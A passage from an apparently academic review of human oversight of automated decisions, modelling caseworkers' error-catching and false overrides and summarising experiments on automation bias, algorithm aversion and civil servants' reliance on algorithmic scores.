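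An agency therefore cannot tell from an override rate alone whether review works, and this applies to the real rates reported later. The share of overrides that were right is more useful. In this model, review reduces errors exactly when that share is above half, and it is 44% for A and 88% for B. An agency could find it by having a second team decide the 340 overridden claims afresh. To learn the catch rate as well, the team would also have to decide a random sample of the other 9,660 claims, which include the errors that A missed.

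*Human Oversight Done Right* (Walter 2023), a policy brief on the draft AI Act, proposed making this kind of comparison compulsory for high-risk systems. The test would compare outcomes under human oversight with those the machine would have produced alone, and the law would not rely on oversight that failed it. The EDPS similarly calls oversight "effective" when it has a tangible, positive impact on outcomes. Reviewer A would fail both tests, but a court asking whether a human was meaningfully involved would probably be satisfied with her, because she may well read every file and clearly has the power to change results.

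The condition also gets harder to meet as the software improves. When 5% of outputs are wrong, there are 19 right outputs for every wrong one, so the catch rate must be more than 19 times the false override rate. When 1% are wrong, it must be more than 99 times the false override rate. The table applies the two reviewers' rates to worse and better software.

| Share of outputs wrong | Errors in 10,000 claims without review | Errors after A's review | Errors after B's review |
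|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 2,000 | 1,560 | 834 |
| 5% | 500 | 540 | 240 |
| 1% | 100 | 268 | 82 |

Reviewer A is useful with the worst software and harmful with the best, although she works in exactly the same way.

### When one error is worse than the other

So far the model has given every error the same weight. But a tenant who is wrongly refused can lose her home, while a wrongful payment costs the agency money that it may get back. Suppose the agency counts a wrongful refusal as twice as bad as a wrongful payment, and the software errs only by refusing people who are entitled. Its 500 errors then have a total weight of 1,000. After A's review, 350 wrongful refusals remain, and the 190 correct refusals that she overturned have become wrongful payments. The total weight is 890, so her review now helps.

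The result reverses if the software errs only by paying people who are not entitled and A's 190 false overrides take money from people who are entitled. The weight then rises from 500 to 730. A makes the same number of mistakes as before, but they do more harm because they now deprive people of money they are entitled to.

More generally, let $v$ be the value of correcting an error and $h$ the harm of a false override. Review helps when $v \cdot c \cdot e > h \cdot f \cdot (1-e)$. For A's review to help, the errors she corrects must be, on average, at least 1.27 times as serious as the ones she introduces (190 divided by 150). The formula doesn't determine how many wrongful payments are as bad as one wrongful refusal. Somebody has to decide that, preferably before setting targets for reviewers.

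### Why a better machine gets less scrutiny

A check costs $k$ in staff time, and catching an error is worth $v$. If the machine's error rate is $e$ and a check always finds the error, the average check is worth $e \cdot v$, so checking is worthwhile only while $e$ exceeds $k/v$. For example, if a check costs €5 and catching an error is worth €200, the threshold is 2.5%. If checks find only 60% of errors, the threshold rises to about 4.2%.

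More accurate software can therefore lead to more wrong decisions. Suppose the software is wrong in 5% of claims, and caseworkers check every file and catch 60% of the errors without introducing new ones. Of 10,000 claims, 200 are then decided wrongly. If a new version is wrong in only 3% of claims, checking no longer pays, so the agency stops checking and 300 claims are decided wrongly. By its own figures the agency is better off, because it saves €50,000 on checks and loses €20,000 through the extra errors, but the 100 additional claimants who get a wrong decision are worse off.

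The caseworker's own calculation may differ from the agency's. For her, $k$ is the effort of reading and the pile of files that grows in the meantime, and $v$ is whatever she gains from catching a mistake, which may be nothing. *When Thinking Pays Off* (2025) models a person who can either accept a machine's advice or work out the case alone. She accepts if

$$P_{AI} \ge P_H - \frac{\lambda}{\gamma + \beta},$$

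where $P_{AI}$ and $P_H$ are the machine's and her own chances of being right, $\lambda$ is the effort, $\gamma$ the reward for a correct decision and $\beta$ the penalty for a wrong one. A caseworker who would be right 97% of the time thus defers to software that is right 95% of the time if the effort is worth at least 2% of her combined reward and penalty. To an observer this looks like automation bias. But a warning about automation bias would do little for her, because she doesn't overrate the software.

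Paying people for accuracy is an obvious remedy, but it works less well as the machine improves. *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox* (Yin, Su and Li, 2026) generalises a result by Bastani and Cachon about workers whose pay depends on how often their final answers are right. A worker who submits the machine's output unread is already right with probability $1-p$, where $p$ is the machine's error rate, so her effort can raise her accuracy by at most $p$. If pay rises in proportion to accuracy and the worker is neutral about risk, the expected payment needed to sustain a given effort is at least $C/p$, where $C$ is a constant. Cutting the error rate from 5% to 1% multiplies that minimum by five. Under more elaborate accuracy-based schemes, the minimum grows more slowly as $p$ falls, but still without limit. Random spot checks have the same problem, because the machine had already got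 most of the sampled files right.

Yin and colleagues propose that the employer deliberately show wrong outputs in a known share of tasks and pay a bonus for each one the worker corrects. The reward for checking then depends on that share instead of the machine's accuracy. Their running example is data labelling, and their model assumes that workers can miss errors but never change a correct output to a wrong one. Caseworkers can overturn correct decisions, and a bonus for finding errors might well tempt them to do so more often.

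Checking is also more worthwhile when caseworkers know where the errors are. The Wharton AI & Analytics Initiative's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder*, a summary of Bastani and Cachon's work, favours AI that is predictably strong at some tasks and predictably weak at others. Suppose 410 of the software's 500 errors fall among 1,000 claimants with irregular earnings. The error rate is 41% for them and 1% for everyone else. Caseworkers who check only those 1,000 files do a tenth of the work and see 82% of the errors. Drawing the boundary between human and machine decisions in this way may help claimants more than urging staff to check everything.

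Dell'Acqua tested whether people really slacken in this way by having recruiters work with either a good or a bad AI. Collins, in *Human-AI collaboration*, finds the evidence fragile. The recruiters with the bad AI did better than those with the good AI on a measure based on their confidence, but the difference was only just statistically significant, and only after the analysis added further controls. Collins also expects that the good AI alone would have outperformed the recruiters.

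### Bainbridge's ironies

The incentive model assumes that people could check well if they had reason to. Bainbridge's *Ironies of Automation* (1983), about operators in process plants, argued that often they can't. It cited research showing that even a highly motivated person can keep effective visual attention for only about half an hour on a source where very little happens. Operators also stop monitoring effectively when the automatic controls have worked acceptably for a long time. A classic way to hold their attention was to make them keep a log, but people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. Likewise, a caseworker who must tick a box to confirm that she has considered all the evidence can tick it without having done so.

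The paper's more serious irony is that a company installs automatic control because it does the job better than the operator, and then asks the operator to check that it is working. If a computer weighs more factors than a person can, and faster, the person can judge only whether the result seems acceptable, which is why Bainbridge called the checking "an impossible task".

Reviewers may also lack the skill to spot errors. Bainbridge worried that the operators of her day relied on what they had learned by running plants by hand, and that later generations would not have that experience. A caseworker who has calculated incomes for ten years may recognise a redundancy payment at a glance, while a successor who has only ever approved the software's figures may not. Bainbridge therefore suggested that the most successful systems, which rarely need anyone to step in, may need the most spending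 on training.

Some of Bainbridge's argument about control rooms applies poorly to a benefits office. A file waits until the caseworker opens it, so the half-hour limit on watching a display has little relevance to her work. Her task is also not impossible if she has information that the software lacks, such as the employer's letter. The argument applies best where the caseworker has only the software's own data and repeats its calculation.

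The catch rate seems to fall as the machine improves, even among people who want to do well. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026), drawing on research into human inspectors, argues that people miss a larger share of errors when errors are rare, so verifying very accurate output can cost more than verifying less accurate output. If so, the bottom row of the table above overstates how well both reviewers do, because it assumes that they catch the same share of errors whatever the software's accuracy. Planting errors would make mistakes less rare, but Bainbridge thought it unwise to raise a computer's failure rate artificially, because operators would stop trusting it. Telling caseworkers that the agency plants some errors might reduce this loss of trust.

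### Telling errors apart and being ready to intervene

*Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) uses signal detection theory to explain what affects a reviewer's ability to find errors. Psychologists use the theory to study judgements based on noisy evidence. In a model of the benefits office based on this theory, the caseworker gets an impression from each file of how likely the software's output is to be wrong. Wrong outputs look more suspicious on average, but a correct refusal can sometimes look more suspicious than a wrong one. She overrides the software when her suspicion passes some threshold.

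Her sensitivity is how well she can detect errors. Her response bias is her tendency to report an error, given the evidence she perceives. Researchers usually assume that her impressions of right and wrong outputs follow two bell curves of equal width. They measure sensitivity, written $d'$, as the distance between the curves' centres in standard deviations. They can calculate it from the two rates as $d' = z(c) - z(f)$, where $z$ converts a rate into a position on the standard bell curve.

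The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science illustrates the idea with a memory test. One person recognises 84% of the faces he has seen before and wrongly claims to recognise 16% of the new ones. Another recognises 98% but also claims to recognise half of the new ones. Overall, the first is right 84% of the time and the second 74%, yet $d'$ is 2 for both. Their memories are equally good, but the second person says yes more readily.

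Reviewers A and B, by contrast, are about equally reluctant to intervene but differ in sensitivity, with $d'$ roughly 1.5 for A and 2.9 for B. A catches half as many errors as B. If a manager looked only at that difference and told A to intervene more often, she could match B's catch rate only by also overturning about 960 correct outputs, and about 1,160 errors would remain.

She should in fact intervene less. *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation* (2018) sets out the standard method for finding the best threshold from the frequency of errors and the costs and benefits of each outcome. In the notation used here it is

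$$\beta^* = \frac{1-e}{e} \cdot \frac{h}{v}.$$

The caseworker should override the machine only if what she sees in the file is at least $\beta^*$ times as likely when the output is wrong as when it is right. If overriding a right output is as bad as accepting a wrong one, and the machine's error rate is 5%, $\beta^*$ is 19. At that threshold A would override fewer than a hundred claims and leave about 470 errors, slightly fewer than with no review.

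In this framework, automation bias can mean that the caseworker demands too much evidence before overriding the software, given its accuracy, her own ability and the costs, while algorithm aversion means that she demands too little. With equal costs, A therefore shows algorithm aversion, even though she misses 70% of the software's errors. Caseworkers should lean somewhat towards the software's conclusion. *Quantifying Retrospective Human Responsibility in Intelligent Systems* (2023) explains that a person working with a classifier should use two thresholds, so that she accepts a conclusion more readily when the classifier has also reached it.

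Automation bias can also reduce sensitivity. A caseworker who reads the employer's letter and signs the refusal anyway has set her threshold too high. If she never opens the letter, and nothing else in the file distinguishes a wrong refusal from a right one, her sensitivity, $d'$, is zero. In this model, selective adherence means that the caseworker uses different thresholds for different groups of claimants.

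A warning may therefore move only the threshold, and accuracy figures may not show what has changed. *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026) warns that two designs for AI support can lead to the same accuracy while changing how much evidence people require, and reports that expertise in the field did not prevent this. Sensitivity can also change. *Humans supervising Artificial intelligence* describes two online experiments in which participants checked information that AI had extracted. How well they detected errors depended on what they had learned beforehand and on how the screen presented the information.

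### What the model leaves out

These calculations need a right answer, which discretionary decisions often lack. Langer and colleagues extend their account to unfair outputs, but acknowledge that somebody must first choose a standard of fairness. An agency could measure reviewers against a panel of senior colleagues, but the catch rate would then show only how often the reviewers agree with the panel.

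The model also leaves out the value of being heard. AlgoSoc, a Dutch research programme on algorithms and society, lists purposes for a human reviewer beyond accuracy, such as giving reasons, respecting people's dignity and being accountable. *Better Together*, an article on the EU's AI Act, adds empathy and attention to context. When the software is wrong in 1% of claims, reviewer B removes only 18 errors per 10,000 claims, which may not justify his salary, but a tenant facing eviction may still want a person to answer her objections. A hearing can also improve accuracy, because she can explain a payment that is unclear from the tax record.

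Finally, the model treats errors as independent, as do Yin and colleagues, but software often repeats the same mistake. If it counts every redundancy payment as wages, a factory closure can produce hundreds of wrong refusals in a month. The agency cannot predict this from last year's error rate, and caseworkers who had sensibly stopped checking will miss nearly all of these errors. Catching the first one, however, is then worth far more than $v$, because the agency can correct the rule and reopen the other refusals. The caseworker has to report the error for this to happen, since her colleagues will go on signing the same wrong refusals if she only corrects her own file.

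## Laboratory experiments on over-reliance and aversion

The model of review took the catch rate and the false override rate as given. Experimenters can measure both in a laboratory, because they decide when the machine is wrong and always know the right answer. Psychologists have mostly run such experiments with students and paid online participants. In some experiments, people followed a machine even when the evidence in front of them contradicted it. In others, they stopped relying on a machine that performed better than they did, or preferred a machine's advice to a person's. These findings conflict less than they appear to.

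### Following a fallible aid

*Does automation bias decision-making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999) reports a flight-simulator experiment in which half of 80 students had a fallible automated aid. In eight trials of just over eight minutes each, the students used a joystick to keep a symbol on a moving target. They also had to press a button whenever a gauge entered its red zone or their aircraft passed a marker on a map. The target took most of their attention, which made it tempting to rely on the aid to monitor the gauges. In Skitka's report to NASA, which describes the same design, students with the aid followed about two-thirds of its wrong directives and missed about 40% of the events it failed to announce.

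Individuals varied widely around these averages. Of the 39 aided students in Skitka's analysis, one resisted all six wrong directives and nine followed all six.

The NASA figures also show that the students' supervision achieved little. The aid alone would have been right on 88 of the 100 events, and students who had both the aid and instruments that never erred got 88.67 right. They coped with 47% of the aid's twelve failures, but this was nearly offset by slips and needless overrides on about 6% of the 88 events where the aid was right. Even the small net gain may be overstated, because Skitka counted any response to an unannounced event, correct or not, as noticing it.

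In the 1999 article, students without the aid outperformed those who had it on the events the aid failed to announce, but not on all 100 events together, although the abstract states the advantage without this qualification. If anything, the NASA totals overstate the unaided students' performance. These students scored 71.85 on the 88 ordinary events and 83.68 overall, which implies nearly full marks on the other twelve, including the six where the aid misled its users.

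A lighter workload does not seem to explain the errors, since students with the aid tracked the target no better than the others and found the job no easier. Those who felt the aid had taken over responsibility for the gauges and the map made more errors of both kinds. Those who thought it often gave wrong directives made fewer, according to Skitka's table of correlations, although she describes the opposite relationship in the text.

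In a follow-up with 144 students, Skitka found no detectable difference between pairs and individuals in either kind of error. Forty-eight students worked alone and the rest in pairs, with a co-pilot who shared the monitoring while solving multiplication problems. An agency that requires a second caseworker to countersign refusals should not assume that this doubles the scrutiny. Telling students about the two errors beforehand cut the number of wrong directives they followed from 3.84 to 2.59 out of six, but they missed just as many unannounced events. This suggests that the errors have different causes. A student who has been warned can check an instruction on the screen, but when the aid gives no alert, nothing reminds him to look.

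### Losing faith after an error

Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey studied the opposite failure in *Algorithm Aversion* (2015). In the first of their five studies, 361 people acted as admissions officers at a business school. They received eight facts about each of a series of real former applicants, such as test scores and work experience, and predicted the applicant's percentile rank among classmates. A statistical model made predictions from the same facts.

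Some participants saw 15 of the model's predictions next to the true results, some made 15 predictions of their own and saw how accurate they were, some did both, and some did neither. Everyone then chose whether the model's predictions or their own would determine their pay for ten more applicants, at $1 for each prediction within five percentiles of the truth.

The model's predictions were off by 22 percentiles on average, compared with 27 for the participants' own, and someone who relied on their own predictions could expect to earn about 40 cents less. Yet people who had seen the model's results were less likely to choose it than people who had not, even when they had also seen it outperform them. On a five-point scale, average confidence in the model was 3.04 among those who had seen no results and 2.49 among those who had seen only the model's. Seeing their own larger errors had much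 less effect on participants' confidence in their own predictions. That confidence averaged 2.70 among those who had seen no results and 2.47 among those who had seen only their own, a difference that was not statistically reliable.

In two further studies, the model had a bigger advantage. Participants ranked American states by their number of airline passengers, and their errors were nearly twice as large as the model's. Seeing the model perform still made people less likely to choose it, but the effect was smaller. In the smaller study, with 410 people, it was no longer statistically significant among those who had seen the model outperform human forecasts. In the larger study, with 1,036 people, many participants thought the model more likely than themselves to make a perfect prediction. Of these, 63% chose the model if they had not seen it perform and 55% if they had, so the "aversion"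 in this group was a drop of eight percentage points, and most still chose the model.

Some of the lost confidence was reasonable, because people had expected too much of the model. In the larger study, those who had seen no forecasting results expected it to rank 30 of the 50 states exactly right, but it managed about 6. The mistake was in how they compared the model with themselves, because they also expected to get about 17 exactly right, and participants managed about 2. Dietvorst and colleagues found that people who had seen the model perform were about as confident in it as in the human forecaster, and that most people who were equally confident in both chose the human. These participants seem to have treated human judgement as the default and required the model to be clearly better.

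Participants also rated people better than the model at learning from mistakes and improving with practice. They might be right in a benefits office, because software can keep repeating a mistake that a caseworker would make only once.

### Preferring the algorithm's advice

Logg, Minson and Moore (2019), in *Algorithm appreciation*, reported what looked like the reverse. Their participants made an estimate, received advice and could then revise the estimate. Everyone in a given experiment got the same advice, but some read that it came from an algorithm and others that it came from people. The main measure was weight on advice:

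$$\text{weight on advice} = \frac{\text{revised estimate} - \text{first estimate}}{\text{advice} - \text{first estimate}}$$

A person who ignores the advice scores 0%, and one who adopts it completely scores 100%. If a caseworker would have awarded €400 but settles on €320 after the software proposes €300, she has given the advice a weight of 80%.

| What participants estimated | Number of participants | Weight on "algorithm's" advice | Weight on "people's" advice |
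|---|---|---|---|
| A person's body weight, from a photograph | 202 | 45% | 30% |
| Songs' positions in next week's chart | 215 | 37% | 21% |
| How a stranger would rate a possible date | 286 | 38% | 26% |

Logg and colleagues asked 119 researchers to predict the outcome of the dating experiment. On average, the researchers wrongly expected participants to give more weight to the human advice.

The advice in these experiments was an average of many people's estimates and was usually good. In the weight-estimation task, the person in the photograph weighed 164 pounds and the advice was 163. Participants improved their accuracy by moving their estimates towards the advice, so the experiments cannot show whether people would have followed an algorithm just as readily when it was badly wrong.

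People who prefer algorithmic advice may still rely on it too little. In a further experiment with 671 participants, Logg and colleagues explained that the human advice came from one randomly chosen person and the algorithm's advice from the estimates of 314 people. To be as accurate as possible, participants should have given the person's advice a weight of about 50% and the algorithm's 100%. They gave the person's advice 24% and the algorithm's 34%, so they under-relied on the algorithm by 66 percentage points, compared with 26 for the person, even though they gave the algorithm more weight.

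### Reconciling aversion and appreciation

The two sets of results differ mainly because of whether participants had already seen the algorithm make a mistake. Logg and colleagues' participants had not. Neither had the control groups of Dietvorst and colleagues, and as Logg and colleagues point out, those groups either preferred the model or were indifferent. The two teams' results therefore largely agree for people in the same situation. The disagreement arose later, when other researchers cited the 2015 article as proof that people dislike algorithms in general.

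People's willingness to rely on an algorithm also depends on whose judgment it would replace. Logg and colleagues reused the airline task with 403 people who had no information about past performance. When the alternative was another participant's estimate, 88% chose to have the algorithm determine their bonus, compared with 66% when the alternative was their own estimate. Dietvorst and colleagues saw a similar difference between their studies and suggested that aversion may be stronger among people whose forecasts the algorithm could replace. A caseworker is in that position whenever software recommends a decision she used to make herself.

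The type of task has a less consistent effect. Dietvorst and Bartels (2022) cite research in which people preferred not to use algorithms for medical decisions and hesitated to use them for tasks that seem subjective. But Logg and colleagues found that people preferred the algorithm even for predicting romantic attraction, which is highly subjective. Perhaps people object less to an algorithm that only predicts somebody's taste than to one that decides what will happen to them.

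Timing alone cannot explain everything, because people do not always stop relying on a system after seeing it err. Logg and colleagues mention a 1999 experiment in which people continued to side with an expert system after it had made errors. The students in the flight simulator knew that their aid was fallible and encountered twelve failures, yet they still followed most of the wrong directives.

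Feedback may explain the difference. Dietvorst's participants saw the true result after every prediction, so they could not overlook the model's mistakes. In the simulator, a gauge that the student ignored went back to normal after ten seconds, so a student who had stopped looking at the gauges would never learn that the aid had missed something. If so, the same person could over-rely on a machine while its errors go unnoticed, then abandon it after noticing an obvious error. None of these experiments varied feedback and the effort of checking together, so this explanation is still a conjecture.

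A benefits office may give caseworkers an unrepresentative picture of how well its software performs. A caseworker hears about a wrong refusal if the claimant challenges it successfully. She seldom hears about a correct refusal, or about a claimant who was overpaid and didn't report it. Her trust in the software could then depend on how many claimants complain, which may have little to do with how often the software is wrong.

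### Mistaken beliefs or plain dislike

People may turn away from a machine after an error because they believe it is bad at the job, or because they dislike machines regardless of how well they perform. An agency needs to know which, because publishing the software's track record could correct the belief but would not change the dislike. In an abstract reposted by The Living Library, the law professor Cass Sunstein and Jared Gaffe list mechanisms of both sorts. A desire for agency and a moral or emotional reaction against algorithmic judgement are matters of taste. Ignorance of why algorithms perform well and the idea that human experts have unique knowledge are matters of belief. They also list a harsher reaction to an algorithm's errors than to a person's, which could be a matter of either taste or belief.

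Antoniou (2025), in *Understanding the Source of Algorithmic Aversion*, adapts a model of gender discrimination to separate the two. An evaluator has to approve or reject a piece of work and knows whether a human or an algorithm produced it. She begins with a belief $\hat\mu_g$ about the average ability of that group $g$ and then gets a noisy impression $s$ of the work itself. Under the model's assumption that these quantities follow bell curves, she approves if

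$$\frac{\tau_q\,\hat\mu_g + \tau_\eta\, s}{\tau_q + \tau_\eta} \ge c_g,$$

where $\tau_q$ and $\tau_\eta$ measure how precise her prior belief and her impression are, and $c_g$ is her distaste for work from that group. The left side is her best estimate of the quality.

Suppose she expects a quality of 10 from humans and 6 from algorithms, and a particular answer looks like an 8. If her belief and her impression are equally precise, she rates the answer 9 when a human wrote it and 7 when an algorithm did. If her impression is nine times as precise as her belief, the ratings are 8.2 and 7.8. Better information shrinks a gap that comes from beliefs but does not change the distaste $c_g$. Aversion that disappears when quality is easy to judge therefore comes from beliefs, while aversion that persists suggests distaste.

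In the experiment, online participants judged whether five answers to economic questions were correct. Some believed that human economists had written the answers, and others believed that AI chatbots had. The questions were either objective or subjective, to vary how clearly people could judge quality. Participants did not systematically favour the human answers, so there was no aversion to trace to a source using the model.

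Antoniou suggests that participants may have thought the two sources equally capable and had no preference for either. In theory, a high opinion of chatbots' ability could also have hidden a dislike of them, though the data showed no sign of this. The result has little bearing on the aversion that Dietvorst and colleagues found, because marking a stranger's answer does not require giving up one's own judgement.

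Other work by economists that Antoniou reviews is similarly mixed. In one experiment, investors cared about returns and not about whether a person or an algorithm managed the money. In another, information about an algorithm's performance made people use it more, but still less than they should have. In a third, people were reluctant to delegate moral decisions to a machine. The performance result suggests that at least some under-use comes from people's beliefs about how well an algorithm performs. The reluctance over moral decisions may be closer to a preference, and could matter more for deciding whether to remove a child from a family than for calculating a tenant's income.

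### Experts doing their own work

Experts doing their own kind of task might be better at spotting a machine's mistakes than students with no experience of flying aircraft. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (Ziadeh and Knoche, 2025) offers a reason to expect this. Experts in a field depend less on a system's explanation of a particular recommendation, because they can often decide from the raw data. For example, a clinician can choose a treatment from the patient's results, and an experienced caseworker can read the employer's letter.

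The 37 user studies that Ziadeh and Knoche categorised had conflicting results. Even among studies in which the system made a single recommendation for a person to accept or reject, some found automation bias in experts and others did not. Ziadeh and Knoche attribute part of the inconsistency to poorly described tasks, tasks without realistic context, and too few tests with the people who would use the system. They also report that users with too much to process may defer to a system or stop using it, and that nobody yet understands why their responses differ.

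Skitka's colleagues had professional pilots fly a simulated trip from Los Angeles to San Francisco, during which the cockpit's alert system falsely announced an engine fire. Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) reports that the experimenters had reminded the pilots that five other indicators would show a real fire. Nearly all the pilots shut the engine down anyway. Yet in a questionnaire afterwards, they answered that the alert alone was not enough to diagnose a fire and that without other signs it would be safer to leave the engine running.

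Logg and colleagues found experts relying too little on algorithms. They compared 70 American national security professionals with 301 online participants on four questions, including whether Britain would start the formal process of leaving the EU by July 2017. The online participants gave more weight to advice from an algorithm than from people, while the professionals largely ignored both. When both groups received algorithmic advice, the professionals' forecasts were less accurate. That comparison covers only three forecasts, and the advice for one was badly wrong, giving a 12% chance of sanctions over a cyberattack shortly before they were imposed. The study is better evidence that these experts resisted advice than that resisting advice makes experts less accurate in general.

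The pilots had to respond quickly to a fire alert and had no earlier judgement of their own to defend. The security professionals had time to think, and had already committed themselves to a forecast when the advice arrived. A caseworker who sees the software's recommendation as soon as she opens the file has no earlier judgement to defend either, while one who must record her own view first is more like the security professionals. Which way officials err may therefore depend less on their expertise than on whether they see the advice before or after forming their own judgement.

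The raw-data argument applies to officials only if the mistake is visible in the data and they have time to check it. A caseworker with twenty years' experience of benefit law may know nothing about how employers code payments in the tax records.

### What a laboratory session leaves out

The eight simulator trials took 67 minutes in all, and the laboratory studies by Dietvorst and colleagues took about 20. The simulator's aid also failed on 12 events in 100, far more often than an agency would want from its software. The experiments were too short to show how a caseworker might change over several years with a more reliable system. She could become more complacent because almost nothing goes wrong, or she could learn which kinds of claim the software handles badly and check only those.

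The experiments on aversion also removed a strong reason to accept a machine's answer, which is that it saves work. Dietvorst's participants had to make all their predictions whether or not they chose the model. For a caseworker with sixty files, signing the recommendation is quicker than reading the attachments, and overriding it may mean writing a justification. People who reject a model when using it saves no effort might readily accept it when it does, so the rates of aversion in these studies are probably a poor guide to how often busy officials would reject a recommendation.

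The consequences of a mistake in a benefits office differ from those in the laboratory in size and in who bears them. A participant who wrongly rejected the model lost some of her own bonus, whereas a caseworker's mistake harms the tenant. Knowing that a family could lose its home might make a caseworker read more carefully than a student paid per prediction, or fear of blame might make her follow the recommendation because it is easier to defend. Experimenters cannot find out which by raising the bonus, since that changes only what the decision-maker stands to lose.

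## Experiments with civil servants

Few participants in the laboratory studies did work that resembled the task. Researchers have since given short invented cases, known as vignettes, to Dutch civil servants and police officers, American military cadets and caseworkers at nonprofit organisations. In one of these experiments, 95% of civil servants set an algorithm's score aside. In another, caseworkers who received wrong suggestions got about half as many answers right as they would have without them. The tasks differed in many ways, most notably in how easily participants could check the advice.

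### Which teacher to let go

Alon-Barkat and Busuioc ran three experiments in the Netherlands in which participants acted as members of a secondary school's board. The school had hired three teachers for a trial year and could keep only two, so each participant chose which one to let go. The scenario was based on the case of Sarah Wysocki, an American teacher who lost her job over an algorithm's score despite a good record. Dutch school boards include parents and other volunteers, so ordinary citizens can face this kind of decision.

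Participants saw a table with a personnel officer's short written evaluation of each teacher and a score from 1 to 10 that predicted the teacher's future performance. The evaluation was positive for one teacher, mixed for another and negative for the third. The scores were 8, 6 and 4, and the teacher with the negative evaluation never received the 4. Some participants read that a machine-learning algorithm had produced the scores, and the others read that consultants had. Both groups read that the scores were 95% accurate. Participants who let go the teacher with the lowest score counted as following the score.

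| Share who followed the score | Study 1: public (605) | Study 2: public (904) | Study 3: civil servants (1,345) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score from an algorithm | 11.5% | 10.8% | 4.8% |
| Score from consultants | 11.9% | 9.5% | 8.6% |
| Low-scoring teacher had a Dutch name | – | 8.6% | 8.3% |
| Low-scoring teacher had a Moroccan name | – | 12.3% | 5.0% |

In the first study, about four in five participants let go the teacher with the negative evaluation, whether the score came from an algorithm or from consultants. The second study had a similar result. In the two combined, 11.1% of participants followed the score when it came from an algorithm and 10.5% when it came from consultants. Given the margin of error, the algorithm label could have lowered the share who followed the score by up to about two percentage points or raised it by up to about four. The studies therefore rule out a large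 preference for algorithms in this task, but not a small one.

The second study also tested selective adherence. For some participants, all three teachers had typical Dutch surnames. For others, the one with the lowest score was called El Amrani, a common name among Dutch citizens of Moroccan descent. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc analysed the 792 participants of Dutch descent and found that 12.3% followed the low score when the teacher had the Moroccan name, compared with 8.6% when she had a Dutch one.

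This evidence is fragile. The gap amounts to about 14 of the 383 people who saw the Moroccan name. It is statistically significant in a one-sided test (p = .04), which looks only for an effect in the predicted direction, but not in an ordinary two-sided test (p = .08). When Alon-Barkat and Busuioc left out participants who had misread the task, the shares were 9.5% and 7%, and the gap was no longer significant.

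Contrary to the two researchers' prediction, algorithms did not make the pattern worse either. Among participants who thought consultants had produced the scores, 12.9% followed the low score for the Moroccan name and 6.2% for a Dutch one. Among those who thought an algorithm had produced them, the figures were 11.6% and 10.6%. The difference between these two gaps could be due to chance, so Alon-Barkat and Busuioc treat selective adherence as common to both sources. But the only evidence specific to algorithms is the gap of one percentage point.

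### Civil servants after the benefits scandal

The third study surveyed 1,345 of the 3,294 civil servants invited through a panel run by a government-owned research programme. They worked in ministries, municipalities, provinces, water boards, defence and the police. The survey went out in February 2021, weeks after the Dutch government resigned over the childcare benefits scandal, in which the tax authority used an algorithm that treated nationality as a sign of risk.

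The civil servants were less willing to follow the algorithm (4.8%) than the consultants (8.6%), and this difference is unlikely to be chance (p = .006). The ethnic pattern also reversed, as they followed the low score less often for the teacher with the Moroccan name (5.0%) than for one with a Dutch name (8.3%; two-sided p = .02). This shows the danger of a one-sided test, which would have treated the reversal as no effect.

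Alon-Barkat and Busuioc think the scandal most likely explains both changes. A third of the civil servants mentioned it when asked for an example of how public bodies use algorithms. Among the 498 who had not known that public bodies used algorithms, 6.9% followed the algorithm and 8.8% the consultants, a difference that was not statistically significant. The explanation also fits the fact that the share that followed the consultants was about the same as in the second study, while the share that followed the algorithm fell by more than half.

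Other explanations are possible, because nobody had given civil servants the same task before the scandal. Participants in the third study were older than those in the second (55 on average, compared with 47), and more of them were men. They all saw the strongest conflict between score and evaluation, in which the teacher with the lowest score had the best evaluation. They may also have wanted to look unprejudiced, particularly in a survey from a panel with links to their employer. This could explain the ethnic reversal, which appeared with the consultants' scores as well as the algorithm's.

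How strongly these experiments support selective adherence depends heavily on whether the scandal temporarily suppressed a habit that officials normally have. If it did, the second study is the better guide to ordinary times. If it did not, the two results largely cancel out. In the two studies combined, participants followed the low score in 7.8% of cases with a Moroccan name and 8.4% with a Dutch one.

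### What the comparison with consultants leaves open

All three studies compared reliance on an algorithm with reliance on the same advice from people, and found no automation bias by that measure. They can't rule out over-reliance by the other two measures, which compare people's decisions with those they would make without advice, and their reliance with the accuracy of the advice.

Every group saw scores before choosing which teacher to let go, so it is unknown how many decisions the scores changed. Some participants who appeared to follow the scores may have chosen carelessly or at random. In the first study, 11.5% of the algorithm group let go the teacher with the lowest score, but almost as many (11.2%) let go the teacher who had neither the lowest score nor the worst evaluation.

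Judged by accuracy, participants may have relied on the score too little. They read that it was 95% accurate, yet about nine in ten set it aside in favor of a few sentences from one personnel officer. But the teachers were invented, so there is no fact about who would have taught well, and neither a catch rate nor a false override rate can be calculated.

About one in nine participants from the general public dismissed a better-reviewed teacher who had a low score, and she would lose her job whether the score came from a consultant or a computer.

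The table also put the contrary evidence beside the score, whereas the tenant's caseworker has to open the employer's letter to find it. Because the experiment showed every participant this evidence, it can't measure how many would have decided without looking for it.

### Police officers and their own judgement

Officials can also accept or reject advice based on their professional experience. Selten, Robeer and Grimmelikhuijsen tested this in *‘Just like I thought’* with 124 Dutch police officers in May and June 2021, also within months of the scandal. The officers read about a burglary, a cash machine robbery and a stabbing. In each case they had to choose between two places to intercept the fleeing offenders, and a mock AI system recommended one. Dutch police were developing a similar system. Some officers did not finish all three cases, so the experiment produced 294 decisions.

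In interviews, officers had said which place they would normally favour. For example, they said that people who rob cash machines almost always escape by fast car on a motorway, so they would favour the place near the motorway entrance. The AI recommended either the expected place or the other one, at random, and gave either no explanation or a single sentence. In the robbery case, the explanation for the unexpected place was that the suspects could then not escape into the neighbouring town.

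| Average trust in the recommendation (1 to 7) | No explanation | Explanation |
|---|---|---|
| AI recommended the expected place | 5.26 | 5.25 |
| AI recommended the other place | 4.73 | 4.98 |

Officers trusted the expected recommendation more, by an estimated 0.38 points, about a third of a standard deviation. Explanations raised trust by an estimated 0.13 points, which was not statistically significant. Selten and colleagues conclude that prior knowledge matters far more than explanation. Their data don't support so strong a conclusion, because the margin of error for explanations extends to 0.40 points, so the true effect could be as large as that of agreement. Based on the averages, explanations may have raised trust only when the AI contradicted the officer, which is when they would be most useful, but the experiment was too small to confirm this.

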